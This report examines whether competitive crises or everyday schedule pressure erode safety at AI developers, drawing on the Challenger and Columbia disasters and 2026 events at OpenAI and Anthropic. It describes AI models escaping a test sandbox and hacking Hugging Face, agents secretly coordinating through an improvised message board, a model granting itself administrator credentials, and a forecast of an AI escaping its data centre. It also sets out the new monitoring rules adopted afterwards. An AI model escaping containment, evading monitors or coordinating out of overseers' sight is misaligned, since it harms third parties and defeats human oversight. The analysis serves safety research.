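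Managers cannot always tell which kind of threat they face. In the studies that George and colleagues review, managers' perceptions of the two kinds correlated at 0.50 to 0.56, so the two often appear together, but one can occur without the other. When the threat is ambiguous, George and colleagues expect managers to respond to both possibilities at once and keep the responses separate. They also note that prospect theory's predictions become more like those of threat-rigidity theory when losses and uncertainty are extreme.

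An outage can start as a threat to a company's control and become a threat to its resources. If the outage continues after engineers have found the cause, the company's main worry becomes losing customers. Managers may then approve a risky repair they would have rejected in the first hour.

A rival's release mostly threatens resources, so it is the crisis most likely to lead to risk-taking. A scandal could threaten resources or control. The theory predicts that managers will respond unconventionally if customers are leaving, but will copy an accepted remedy if a regulator or court may start dictating what the company does. George and colleagues mention that Nike responded to criticism of its employment practices in Asia by pointing to a code of conduct that an independent body would audit. A developer facing both threats might publish a similar commitment while bringing forward a launch to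 win customers back, and anyone who looked only at the commitment would think the developer had become more careful.

The reconciliation works less well for early launches. George and colleagues treat conventional actions as safer because outsiders rarely punish an organisation for doing what its peers do. Frequent launches are conventional among AI developers, so an early launch can be both familiar and dangerous. Both theories then predict the same decision, and separating resources from control does not help to tell them apart.

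### Whether the theories apply to AI developers

Much of this evidence comes from studies of individuals choosing between small or imaginary sums of money, or from studies of old industries such as shipbuilding. An AI developer is an organisation whose market changes within months, so critics can fairly doubt that either kind of study predicts how it will behave.

A few senior executives make most release decisions at AI developers, so individual psychology probably matters more there than it would where dozens of people had to agree. Laughhunn and colleagues found the attraction to risk among working managers, including some asked to decide on behalf of their companies. Audia and Greve found that large shipbuilders took fewer risks than small ones regardless of their results, which they attribute partly to slow communication and multiple approvals. A young AI developer may have fewer of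 these constraints. *Variable Risk Preferences in New Firm Growth and Survival* (Wennberg, Delmar and McKelvie, 2016) extends the framework to new ventures, using aspiration levels and focus of attention.

This reply makes the theory plausible for AI developers but cannot show how large the effect is. To measure that, researchers would have to follow the same developer's release decisions as it gained and lost the lead.

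### The gamble on an early launch

In the four-week case, the executives will probably still be comparing the company with its position before the rival's release. If so, they will see keeping the original launch date as accepting a loss, and launching in ten days as a chance to avoid it. They may therefore launch early even though they know the unfinished biology study could turn out badly. A month earlier, when the company was ahead, the same executives would have waited for the results.

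They might also launch in ten days with the safeguards that a bad biology result would require. This keeps most of the commercial benefit of launching early, so executives who want to catch up have little reason to oppose it if the safeguards are ready and have few drawbacks. They are more likely to reject it if the safeguards would slow the model or make it refuse many harmless requests, because the launch would then be less likely to win back customers.

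The pressure to gamble should also depend on how far behind the company is. It should be weak if the company's model is still the best at the tasks its customers pay for, because the executives may not feel they have lost anything. It should grow as the gap widens, until the executives begin to fear for the company's survival. At that point they might hold the model back because a disaster could destroy the company, or release it because they think a delay would destroy the company.

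The view would be much weaker if developers cut at least as many tests when they were ahead as when they were behind, given models of similar capability and equally uncertain results. Evidence that executives who launched early had never discussed the unfinished study would also count against it.

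## The view that everyday pressure does more harm than crises

Some sociologists and accident investigators argue that organisations mostly become less safe gradually, through small concessions to the schedule that seem reasonable at the time, and that a crisis then exposes weaknesses that were already there. If an AI developer cuts as many tests when it is ahead of its rivals as when it is behind, their releases can't be the main reason for the cuts.

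The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, which other investigators explained as a bad decision made under pressure. She described a process she called the normalisation of deviance, in which people gradually come to accept warning signs as ordinary because nothing bad has followed them yet. It starts when equipment behaves in a way its designers did not expect, and staff investigate and find a reason to tolerate the problem. The next operation goes well. When the problem returns in a slightly worse form, staff compare it with last time instead of with the original design. This can happen without anyone panicking or knowingly taking a gamble.

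### The Challenger launch decision

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Each booster was built in segments, and a pair of rubber O-rings sealed each joint against hot gas. Forecasters expected temperatures well below freezing overnight, and the engineers feared that cold rubber would be too stiff to seal the joints at ignition. On the coldest launch so far, at a joint temperature of 53°F (12°C), gas had leaked past a ring and left soot behind it. The engineers recommended waiting until the joints were at least that warm.

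Managers at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, objected on a conference call. They said the evidence that cold was to blame was inconclusive, because gas had also leaked past a ring on a launch at 75°F. One of them, Lawrence Mulloy, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April to launch.

Thiokol's staff left the call to confer for about half an hour. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, repeated their case. Jerald Mason, a senior executive, then said managers would have to decide, and told Robert Lund, the vice president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers agreed to recommend a launch without asking the engineers to vote. The next morning a joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

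### Two readings of the decision

The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, concluded that Thiokol's managers had changed their recommendation at Marshall's urging and against their engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. The NASA officials who gave final approval never learned of the engineers' objection. The Commission also described heavy pressure to keep to the schedule. NASA had flown nine shuttle missions in 1985 and planned to fly 24 a year by 1990, and this launch had already slipped several times.

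Vaughan began her research expecting to find managers who had broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she concluded that the managers had followed the rules, which had come to allow a dangerous joint. Hot gas first damaged a ring on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, although the design was supposed to prevent any damage. Engineers calculated that a ring could lose more rubber than that and still seal, and each joint had a second ring as a backup. They classed the damage as an acceptable risk, and later accepted worse damage too. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned through the first ring in one joint and damaged the second. Marshall placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for every flight until the accident.

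Thiokol's engineers had taken part in these approvals. When they asked NASA to wait for warmer weather, they were contradicting years of their company's advice with data that even they considered incomplete. In Vaughan's account, Marshall's managers asked for numerical proof, as they always did, didn't get it, and sincerely believed the launch was safe.

The two readings overlap more than summaries suggest. The Commission gave a chapter to the history of the joint, and one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which each survival makes the next shot seem safer. The readings differ mainly on whether the managers knew that night that they were doing something unusually dangerous.

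Thiokol's reversal supports the Commission. The company changed its advice within half an hour, with the same people looking at the same data. The historical record probably won't offer anything much closer to an observed case of distortion. Lund later testified that in earlier reviews Thiokol had needed to prove it was ready to fly, but that night it had to prove it was not ready.

NASA's conduct fits Vaughan's account better. Earlier on 27 January, its managers had called off a launch attempt because of a faulty hatch handle and strong crosswinds, so they were evidently still willing to delay for dangers recognised in their procedures. They probably resisted a further delay because, after so many flights, they no longer regarded O-ring damage as that kind of danger.

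### Whether a calmer evening would have changed the decision

If NASA had been under no pressure to launch that week, Thiokol's managers would have had less reason to fear annoying their customer and would probably have kept to their first recommendation. Marshall's managers disliked it, but one of them said on the call that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Challenger would then have waited for a warmer day and might well have flown safely.

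However, the faulty joint would still have been in use. Thiokol was already working on a better design, but NASA kept flying the shuttle in the meantime, and another safe flight would have strengthened the belief that grounding it was unnecessary. Removing the acute pressure might therefore have saved that crew but done little to protect a later one. If NASA had stopped flying when the damage first appeared, the engineers would not have been arguing about the temperature the night before a launch.

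The missing evidence is harder to blame on one kind of pressure. The Commission found that only four of the 21 launches at 61°F or above had damaged the rings, while every colder launch had. At the teleconference the engineers left out the flights without damage, which hid most of this pattern. They had only a few hours to prepare, and somebody might have noticed it with a few more days. But nobody had compared the flights with and without damage in the year since the cold launch of January 1985 damaged the rings.

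In the Challenger case, acute pressure on the evening before the launch probably changed the decision, while everyday pressure over the previous four years probably made the accident possible. The events of that evening mainly explain why the launch went ahead on 28 January, but studying the earlier years would be more useful for preventing another accident.

### Columbia

The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 is a better case for the everyday view, because managers had more than two weeks to respond and no launch to approve. On 16 January, about 82 seconds after lift-off, a piece of insulating foam fell from the fuel tank and hit the left wing. Engineers wanted to know how badly the wing was damaged, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for images of the shuttle in orbit, which military satellites or telescopes might have provided. Managers cancelled one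 request and did not pursue the others. On 1 February, hot gas entered the wing through the damaged area as Columbia returned, and all seven crew members died.

NASA had long since stopped treating falling foam as an emergency. The Board found photographs of foam loss on 65 of the 79 missions with usable images, although the design allowed for none. Three months before Columbia's flight, foam from the same part of the tank had struck a booster on another mission. Managers assigned a study but allowed further launches before it was due. When Columbia's engineers asked for images, managers wanted them to show that the images were mandatory, which was hard to do without first seeing the damage. As at Thiokol, the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe.

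NASA was also under steady schedule pressure. It had promised to launch a major section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, and headquarters had sent managers a screensaver that counted down to that date. The Board concluded that the deadline had influenced many decisions before the flight and might have affected how managers treated both foam strikes. Declaring foam a serious danger could have stopped all shuttle flights until engineers fixed the problem.

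Taking the pictures would have required very little of NASA, and the Board judged that the shuttle Atlantis might have been able to rescue the crew if managers had known about the damage early. No acute pressure seems strong enough to explain their refusal. The same pattern had recurred despite seventeen years of reform after Challenger, and NASA set up a technical authority independent of its shuttle managers only after Columbia.

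### Evidence from OpenAI

The nearest thing to such an accident at an AI developer came in July 2026. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how OpenAI's models escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. The breach led journalists to ask how OpenAI had been working beforehand.

The most direct evidence is a New York Times investigation, which Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026) reproduces in part. Months before the breach, two employees emailed senior executives that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time. According to the workers, the company added no security measures. The Times saw the messages, so the evidence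 for the exchange does not depend only on people's memories after the breach.

Nothing in this account suggests an emergency at the time of the emails. The executives cited an ordinary release schedule, much as NASA's managers did. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the investigation, quotes Joshua Saxe of the security company Abundant Security, who said OpenAI had grown extremely fast and cared more about beating competitors than strengthening its own infrastructure. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every safety report seriously and has channels for raising concerns, but acknowledged that it needed to improve faster.

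In August 2026, other current and former employees described the same pressure to WIRED for *The Safety Reckoning Inside OpenAI*, saying that constant competition to ship products had left too little attention for safety. At the end of that month, *The Hugging Face hack could indicate cultural issues at OpenAI* (2026), in MIT Technology Review's newsletter The Algorithm, suggested that the company's culture might be the cause.

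David Robinson helped draft OpenAI's safety framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 major models before resigning after three and a half years at the company. According to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), Robinson wrote that OpenAI was sprinting "from one launch to the next" and not taking enough care. OpenAI responded that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to.

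Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing systems and strengthening their safeguards as problems appear. The argument for it is that developers cannot foresee every problem in a laboratory and can learn from small failures before models become powerful enough to cause large ones. But NASA's engineers also studied the O-ring damage after each flight and thought they were learning from it. A developer is learning if it fixes the cause of a failure or tightens its limits, but not if it only finds reasons why the failure was tolerable, as NASA did. People inside the company can find it hard to tell which they are doing.

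During the 2026 tests, OpenAI found that its agents had improvised a message board to communicate with one another, and Fortune (2026) reports that commentators asked why the company did not then stop the evaluation and pause training. Normalisation would be a good explanation if staff had already seen models do similar things without harm. Staff might also not have understood what they had found, or nobody might have had the authority to stop the test. The outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research had little opportunity to find out, because they had six days at OpenAI's offices and a remit limited to the attack on Hugging Face.

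The Information reports that multiple people at OpenAI described the firm as shocked and unsettled by the breach. People who knowingly accept a large risk should be less surprised when things go wrong, so the shock fits gradual acceptance of the risk somewhat better than a deliberate gamble. But the shock may have been greatest among staff who had nothing to do with the tests.

Complaints about OpenAI's schedule predate the breach. In 2024 the Sun Journal carried a report, based on three anonymous sources, that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressed to rush a new test for catastrophic risks so that GPT-4o could launch on a May date set by the company's leaders. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing began. This looks like everyday pressure because the date was planned, but Google's annual developer conference was due to take place the day after the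 launch, and trying to announce before a rival is a more acute kind of pressure.

Most of these accounts come from people who were unhappy with OpenAI, and journalists sought many of them out because something had gone wrong. A company with thousands of employees probably receives many warnings, and most are not followed by an accident. It is hard to say how much the two emails reveal about the cause of the breach without knowing how often executives gave the same answer about other tests and how those tests turned out. Vaughan's history of the O-rings has the same problem, since she wrote it knowing which of NASA's many accepted risks had destroyed a shuttle. But the AI accounts agree about the schedule, and they come from people at several levels of the company.

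### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

Concern about steady pressure extends beyond OpenAI. Huo (2026), in *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried*, reports that researchers told the American broadcaster NPR that the leading companies were too focused on racing while safety fell behind. A much larger group had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter on the same subject. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that the letter appeared on 28 July 2026 and that its signatories included senior executives.

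The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing progress in automated AI research. They do not call for a slowdown now. They argue that society may need to buy time, but that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, gives the full text and lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among the 1,224 signatories. Both companies endorsed the letter.

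Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* interprets the letter to mean that no laboratory can slow down alone without putting itself at a disadvantage. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. Suppose two developers would both be safer if each spent an extra month on testing. If only one does, the other can launch first and win its customers. Both therefore keep racing, even when there is no crisis.

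The letter describes pressure not to slow down, which is a weaker claim than being unable to slow down. Axios itself reports that OpenAI paused training on its own after the Hugging Face breach. Companies that say competition leaves them no choice also have an interest in being believed, because the claim shifts responsibility to governments.

Even so, the executives' signatures are significant because executives set the schedules that employees complain about, and by signing they agreed publicly that competition discourages them from slowing down. The letter is much less useful as a survey of employees. Signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, according to a count that thezvi quotes. The count was made on the evening the letter came out and used approximate staff totals from LinkedIn.

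The letter's timing also complicates its use as evidence for the everyday view. It came out a week after OpenAI disclosed the breach, so an acute event may have persuaded some people to sign a statement about steady pressure. The worry itself was older, though, as Anthropic had called on 4 June for a coordinated way to pause.

### Separating steady pressure from acute pressure

A company that is always racing may have no calm month to compare with a crisis, but researchers could still look for a sudden change in a longer trend. For example, a developer might spend 40, 36, 32 and 28 days testing four successive models for dangerous capabilities. If the trend continued, the fifth would get 24 days. If a rival then releases a stronger model and the developer tests its fifth model for only 10 days, testing has fallen by 30 days since the first model. The steady trend accounts for 16 of those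 days and the crisis for perhaps 14. If the fifth model had received 23 days, the rival's release would have made almost no difference.

The number of days spent testing is a crude measure, because better automation can shorten a test without weakening it. The researchers would have to compare similar tests and record how many the company finished, how many outside experts took part and how often it launched before the results were ready. They would also need to choose in advance which rival releases counted as acute events, because otherwise they could find one near almost any launch.

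The harm a crisis does also depends on what happens afterward. If the sixth model gets about 20 days of testing, the company has returned to its trend and the damage was temporary. If it gets 10 again, staff have probably come to treat an emergency exception as normal. The crisis would then have caused the everyday problem, and asking which of the two did more harm would make little sense. Vaughan's account is consistent with this, since a waiver granted under pressure can become the precedent for the next one.

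Internal documents could settle some cases more directly. If they show that a company shortened a test before a rival's release, the release cannot be the reason. The OpenAI emails are useful because they date from months before the breach. Records of exceptions would be even better, particularly if they gave the reason for each one. If staff justified the first exception by an emergency and several later ones only by the previous exception, that would be good evidence of normalisation.

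### What everyday pressure predicts for the four-week case

In the four-week case, most of the harm has probably happened before the rival releases its model. The schedule leaves one week after the biology study, which is enough time to confirm good results but perhaps not to build new safeguards if the results are bad. The biologists may also have wanted more participants or a longer study and settled for what the schedule allowed. Keeping the original date would therefore be less safe than it looks.

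If the chief executive brings the launch forward, the decision will seem fairly ordinary to the people involved. They will remember an earlier model that came out before a study was complete and caused no known harm. Somebody will say that the first half of the biology results looks much like last time. Unlike the gamblers that prospect theory describes, they will not feel they are taking an unusual risk. They would probably have agreed to a similar shortcut a few months later to meet an ordinary deadline.

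The company's last several launches would be the best test of this prediction. Suppose the company had held each launch until it had the biology results and enough time to act on them, and had not shrunk the study plan from one model to the next. If the executives then abandoned the study within a day of the rival's release, the crisis would deserve most of the blame, rather than everyday pressure.

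## The view that crises make developers safer

If organisations become less safe gradually, a crisis may make them stop and reverse course. NASA grounded its shuttles after each accident, and it set up an independent technical authority only after losing a second crew. On this view, a crisis gives safety staff the attention, money and authority they cannot get in quiet months.

Before an accident, an engineer who proposes an expensive safeguard has to justify it by a harm that has never happened, while colleagues who want the same computing power for a product can name the customers waiting for it. After an accident, the engineer can point to an actual harm and the people it affected. Executives can defend the expense to investors, and they could lose their jobs if they refuse it. The engineer may have had a plan ready for months, which would let the company act fast. Rivals often come under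 the same scrutiny, in which case the company also loses less market share by slowing down than it would have a month earlier.

### Failed rocket launches

The best-known evidence comes from spaceflight. In *Failing to Learn?* (2010), Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai asked whether organisations that launch rockets learn more from their successes or their failures. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they covered more than 4,600 launches in nine countries between 1957 and 2004, of which 426 failed. They used logistic regression to estimate how an organisation's odds of failing next time varied with its record. Organisations with past failures were less likely to fail than those with none on record.

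Madsen and Desai also estimated how quickly the lessons faded. After one year, organisations kept 89% of what they had learned from failures but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. At those rates, half the knowledge would be gone about six years after a failure and about eight months after a success. Seventeen years after a failure, the time between the Challenger and Columbia accidents, about 14% would remain. These are industry averages and may not apply to NASA, but organisations apparently need to renew even the lessons they have learned well.

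Desai's explanation is nearly the opposite of threat rigidity. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), Desai says a failure makes executives search for solutions and puts them in "a more open mindset". Both accounts could be true at different times, because the study looked at later launches, often months or years after the failure. Executives could have consulted almost nobody in the first week and still learned a great deal by the next year.

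A failure apparently has to be serious before an organisation learns much from it. The shuttle Atlantis lost foam three months before Columbia's flight, but NASA investigated little because the mission had succeeded. After the same kind of foam strike destroyed Columbia, investigators recommended 29 changes. NASA could have learned most of what it needed from Atlantis. Madsen and Desai found that organisations generally learn little from near misses, and warned that managers who look for scapegoats after a failure learn less from it.

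There are reasons for caution in applying this to AI. Organisations that gave up after repeated failures added no later failures to the record, so the survivors may look like better learners than they were. More importantly, a launch company has a commercial reason to fix whatever made its rocket explode, because the satellite was not delivered. An AI developer may have less commercial reason to fix a model that helps someone make a weapon, because the model may still work well for every paying customer.

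### OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's response to the July 2026 breach is the best test of this view at an AI developer so far. OpenAI immediately stopped running its most advanced models in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. Staff then checked each kind of work before restarting it. For two weeks, the company also paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold on 18 August.

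*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety. Experts told Fortune, Forlini's magazine, that the computing power used to investigate the breach had probably cost $4 million to $15 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI, and the research delays probably cost more.

Earlier incidents had not led to a pause. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s models went rogue and hacked Hugging Face*, notes that in May OpenAI had reported another internal model getting around its test environment's restrictions to post benchmark results on the code-sharing site GitHub. That did little harm outside the company. The contrast between the May and July incidents resembles the one between Atlantis and Columbia.

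The changes to monitoring are the strongest evidence that the breach gave safety staff more authority. Before it, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. It now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the breach, undergoes reinforcement learning or evaluations that involve tools. If the system reports a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the safety, security and research teams are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue, whereas on the night before the Challenger launch it was on the engineers who wanted to wait.

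Within weeks of the breach, the company granted much of what the two employees who emailed executives about monitoring had asked for months earlier. This also makes it harder to say whether the pressure distorted the decision or the company was responding to new evidence. The breach showed that the danger was real, but part of the evidence had been available all along, and executives acted on it only once the company was in trouble.

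OpenAI also disclosed more than it had to. It published its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* on 26 August, after the security company CrowdStrike helped check the main findings. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, the company conceded that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. In the weeks after the breach, Anthropic and Meta said their own models had also hacked real systems during testing. OpenAI's crisis may have made it easier for them to admit similar problems, or harder to keep quiet about them.

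The breach was only one cause of OpenAI's caution. On 7 August the company determined that Astra, a model it says took no part in the attack on Hugging Face, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattack capability. OpenAI's safety framework already committed it to pausing development at that point. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the incident had made the work more urgent.

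The halt to code execution came immediately after the breach and before the finding about Astra, so the breach almost certainly caused it. The delay to Astra is much weaker evidence for the view, because OpenAI might have delayed the model even without the breach. The breach could still have contributed to the delay, since people who have just watched their models break into another company may be quicker to decide that an uncertain test result counts as critical.

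### Shlegeris's forecast

Some researchers had doubted that a developer would stop at all. In August 2024 Buck Shlegeris, chief executive of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in a post called *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* that it might not.

The post describes a hypothetical company whose AI systems do nearly all of its research. Staff catch one of them trying to hack its own data centre so that it can run without supervision. Shlegeris expected the company to face great pressure to keep using the system, because stopping would mean giving up an enormous amount of work while rivals were close behind. Sceptics would point out that this was only one incident and suggest a more innocent explanation. People who already feared AI would be alarmed, but they might persuade few others.

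OpenAI's halts count against a simple version of this forecast. The company stopped a lot of valuable work within days, even though a fairly innocent explanation was available. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge told Nolan that the models had never deviated from their assigned goal of scoring well on a hacking test. They had pursued it aggressively, by breaking into the company that held the answers.

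Other details fit the forecast better. OpenAI kept working on customer products throughout. Axios reported that on 19 July, in a separate test, an internal model from the same family as Astra used key material left by other agents to give itself a new administrator credential. OpenAI released Astra less than seven weeks later. Staff had also seen agents misbehaving in June without stopping the test, so evidence of misbehaviour was not enough until an outside company had become a victim.

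The forecast remains mostly untested, because Shlegeris described a harder choice than the one OpenAI faced. OpenAI's models were not trying to escape human control for purposes of their own, and the company could pause part of its training without losing most of its workforce. It also had to deal with an outside victim and a lot of publicity. If a company privately caught a model trying to escape at a time when AI did most of its research, it would have much more to lose by stopping, and fewer people would be asking it to stop.

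### The Preparedness team

While OpenAI was tightening its monitoring, it was also reorganising its Preparedness team. The Financial Times says the company disbanded the team at the end of July. TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave streamlining as the reason. The company was preparing to go public at the time, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

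OpenAI disputed that report on 18 August, saying that research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety. In both accounts, senior people handle separate risks, and the dispute is mainly over whether this still counts as a team.

The new arrangement is defensible, because a central team can end up writing warnings that nobody acts on, and specialists who work beside the engineers may notice problems earlier. But those specialists are now spread across product teams, and TNW points out that no single team sees all the risks together. That matters in a crisis, when somebody may have to argue for stopping a launch on several grounds at once.

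The reorganisation counts against the idea that a shock reliably strengthens the people responsible for safety. In the weeks when they should have had the most influence, OpenAI went ahead with a change that at least some of its staff and former staff saw as a demotion of their work. The reorganisation is weak evidence that the breach made OpenAI less safe, because the company had already dissolved two earlier safety teams, one for "superalignment" and one for "AGI readiness". It also did not prevent the August pause, which came later.

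### Anthropic's delay

A developer can also slow down without an accident. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from data, by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the main passage of the announcement. Anthropic moved the start from November to January because it had decided that the next generation of models needed a higher standard of alignment and security than it could then meet. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern that one had occurred had prompted the delay.

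If that is right, a developer can make this kind of decision without a crisis. The delay is also hard to explain as a response to commercial trouble, because the announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company that has just raised money can wait more easily than one that has just lost customers.

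Still, Anthropic decided this in a year when its own models had hacked real systems during tests and it had watched what happened to OpenAI. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had already called for slower progress, partly because AI had been advancing so fast since roughly the summer. Companies can learn from other companies' failures, so "no incident" may mean only that Anthropic had no new incident of its own that autumn.

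One reader of StanislavKrym's post raised a more basic doubt, asking whether Anthropic might have already finished training some models and been about to spend the time on later stages anyway, in which case the delay would have set it back little. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a false claim this public. Outsiders would need the original training schedule to settle the question.

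The delay probably did little to slow AI progress as a whole. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wrote that the model's estimate was probably a little too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. The group expected a larger effect from Anthropic's separate rule of waiting 14 days before using a new model for capabilities research, if the company followed the rule for long enough.

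Those two or three days are a poor measure of how much safer the delay makes Anthropic, because Amodei's main purpose was to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. If the company does both by January, the delay will have been useful even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have otherwise. If it does neither, the six weeks will have achieved very little.

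### How long the measures last

A pause always ends, so it matters more whether the company's priorities stay changed afterwards. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler argued in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015) that organisations move back and forth between learning from serious errors and forgetting what they learned.

The evidence came from 146 pharmaceutical firms between 1997 and 2004. After a serious drug error, a firm focused more on safety, ran more extensive clinical trials and published more articles on the results, according to *After catastrophic failure, why don't some organizations learn?* in Becker's Hospital Review. But the error also drew the firm away from other goals, such as efficiency and innovation. Managers eventually have to return to those goals, and they then give safety less attention.

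Polidoro described several things that speed up the return. Journalists and the public lose interest. The firm avoids a similar failure for a while, which makes its managers feel safer than they are. New products and cost cuts start to look more urgent. The better the new precautions work, the less reason people see to keep them. NASA's managers similarly came to trust a joint because it had not failed on earlier flights.

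This fits reasonably well with Madsen and Desai's finding that knowledge from failures lasts. An organisation can remember for years why a rocket exploded or a drug harmed people and still stop paying for the extra tests. The pharmaceutical results may also be a poor guide to timing, since a drug takes years to develop and an AI developer can release several models in a year. If attention to safety fades as new products arrive, it could fade at an AI developer within months.

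OpenAI's most visible measures were brief. It launched Astra on 3 September (Horne, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*), 27 days after deciding that the model might be critical. The company's rules allow a release once the safeguards are adequate, and 27 days may have been enough to build them, so the short delay does not prove that OpenAI lost interest. Later that month, it withdrew another planned release (Hale, 2026, *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*). OpenAI was therefore still willing to hold back a model ten weeks after it disclosed the breach, though new worries may explain this better than the events of July.

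The less visible measures will be a better test. Stronger isolation between test systems and the internet was expensive to build, but removing it would save little. Monitoring adds a 20% overhead for as long as it runs, so the company would save every day it went without it. If Haunschild and her colleagues are right, OpenAI is more likely to narrow its monitoring than to dismantle its isolated environments. It could narrow the monitoring without announcing it, by deciding that some kinds of test no longer need the full system.

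### What the view predicts for the four-week case

The four-week case is difficult for this view because the rival's release has not harmed anyone. Research on learning from failure mostly concerns organisations whose own product failed and whose managers looked for the cause. Executives who have just lost the lead will also look for a cause, but probably in their model's abilities and their slow schedule. The shock may free plenty of money and attention without much of either going to safety.

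The crisis could still plausibly help. The chief executive, who has not thought about the testing schedule for months, asks why the launch cannot happen in ten days. The biologists explain that even the original schedule leaves little time to act on a bad result. The chief executive then pays for staff to build the safeguards before the results are in. The company launches in ten days with the protections that a bad result would require, finishes the study anyway and keeps the safeguards ready for its next model. Without the rival's release, it would have reached the fourth week with a worrying result and no safeguards ready.

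The prediction would be much stronger if the crisis were a safety failure. Suppose the company's own model had broken into a hospital's computers during the automated cyberattack test. The executives would probably stop the test, bring in outside investigators and postpone the launch well beyond four weeks. The biologists would get the time they wanted, and perhaps a larger study, even though their work had nothing to do with the break-in.

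In either version, the launch comes too early to show whether the change will last. A researcher should compare the company's testing plans from before the shock with what it does two or three models later. The crisis did some lasting good if the biology studies are longer by then and the company builds safeguards before it needs them. If the new staff have moved to product work and the fourth week is again the only time set aside for problems, the crisis made at most one launch safer.

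## Whether staff fall silent or managers stop listening

Managers may fail to address a danger because nobody tells them about it, or because they hear the warning and carry on anyway. Thiokol's engineers argued against launching Challenger, and two OpenAI employees emailed executives about weak monitoring months before the Hugging Face breach. In both cases managers knew about the concern. But research on ordinary workplaces finds that employees often say nothing, so executives may also decide badly in a crisis because they never hear the worst news.

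Whether staff withheld a concern or managers ignored it affects how to interpret a bad decision. Executives who launch a model without knowing that a safety study is going badly are not gambling on its result, and they may have consulted everyone they could think of. Researchers call it employee silence when staff knowingly withhold concerns or information from people who could act on them. Safety voice means speaking up about a perceived danger to prevent harm.

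### Why employees keep quiet

In *Sounds of Silence*, Morrison and Milliken summarised their 2000 theory of how silence can spread through a whole organisation. They thought the silence started with senior managers who fear criticism, especially from subordinates, whose criticism they find less credible and more threatening. Such managers may also believe, without saying so, that employees mostly look after themselves, that management knows best and that agreement is a sign of a healthy organisation.

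Managers who think this way keep decisions to themselves, set up few channels for reporting problems and get annoyed with people who bring bad news. Employees compare experiences and conclude that speaking up is dangerous or pointless, a shared belief that Morrison and Milliken call a climate of silence. Executives may then mistake the silence for agreement. Rumour can exaggerate the danger. If somebody disagrees with a policy and later misses a promotion, colleagues may blame the disagreement, even if it wasn't the reason.

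Morrison and Milliken expected more silence among staff where decisions are highly centralised, and in very competitive markets where resources are shrinking. A crisis can bring both conditions at once. But a climate of silence takes time to form, so in a crisis lasting a few days, staff probably act on what they already believe about their managers.

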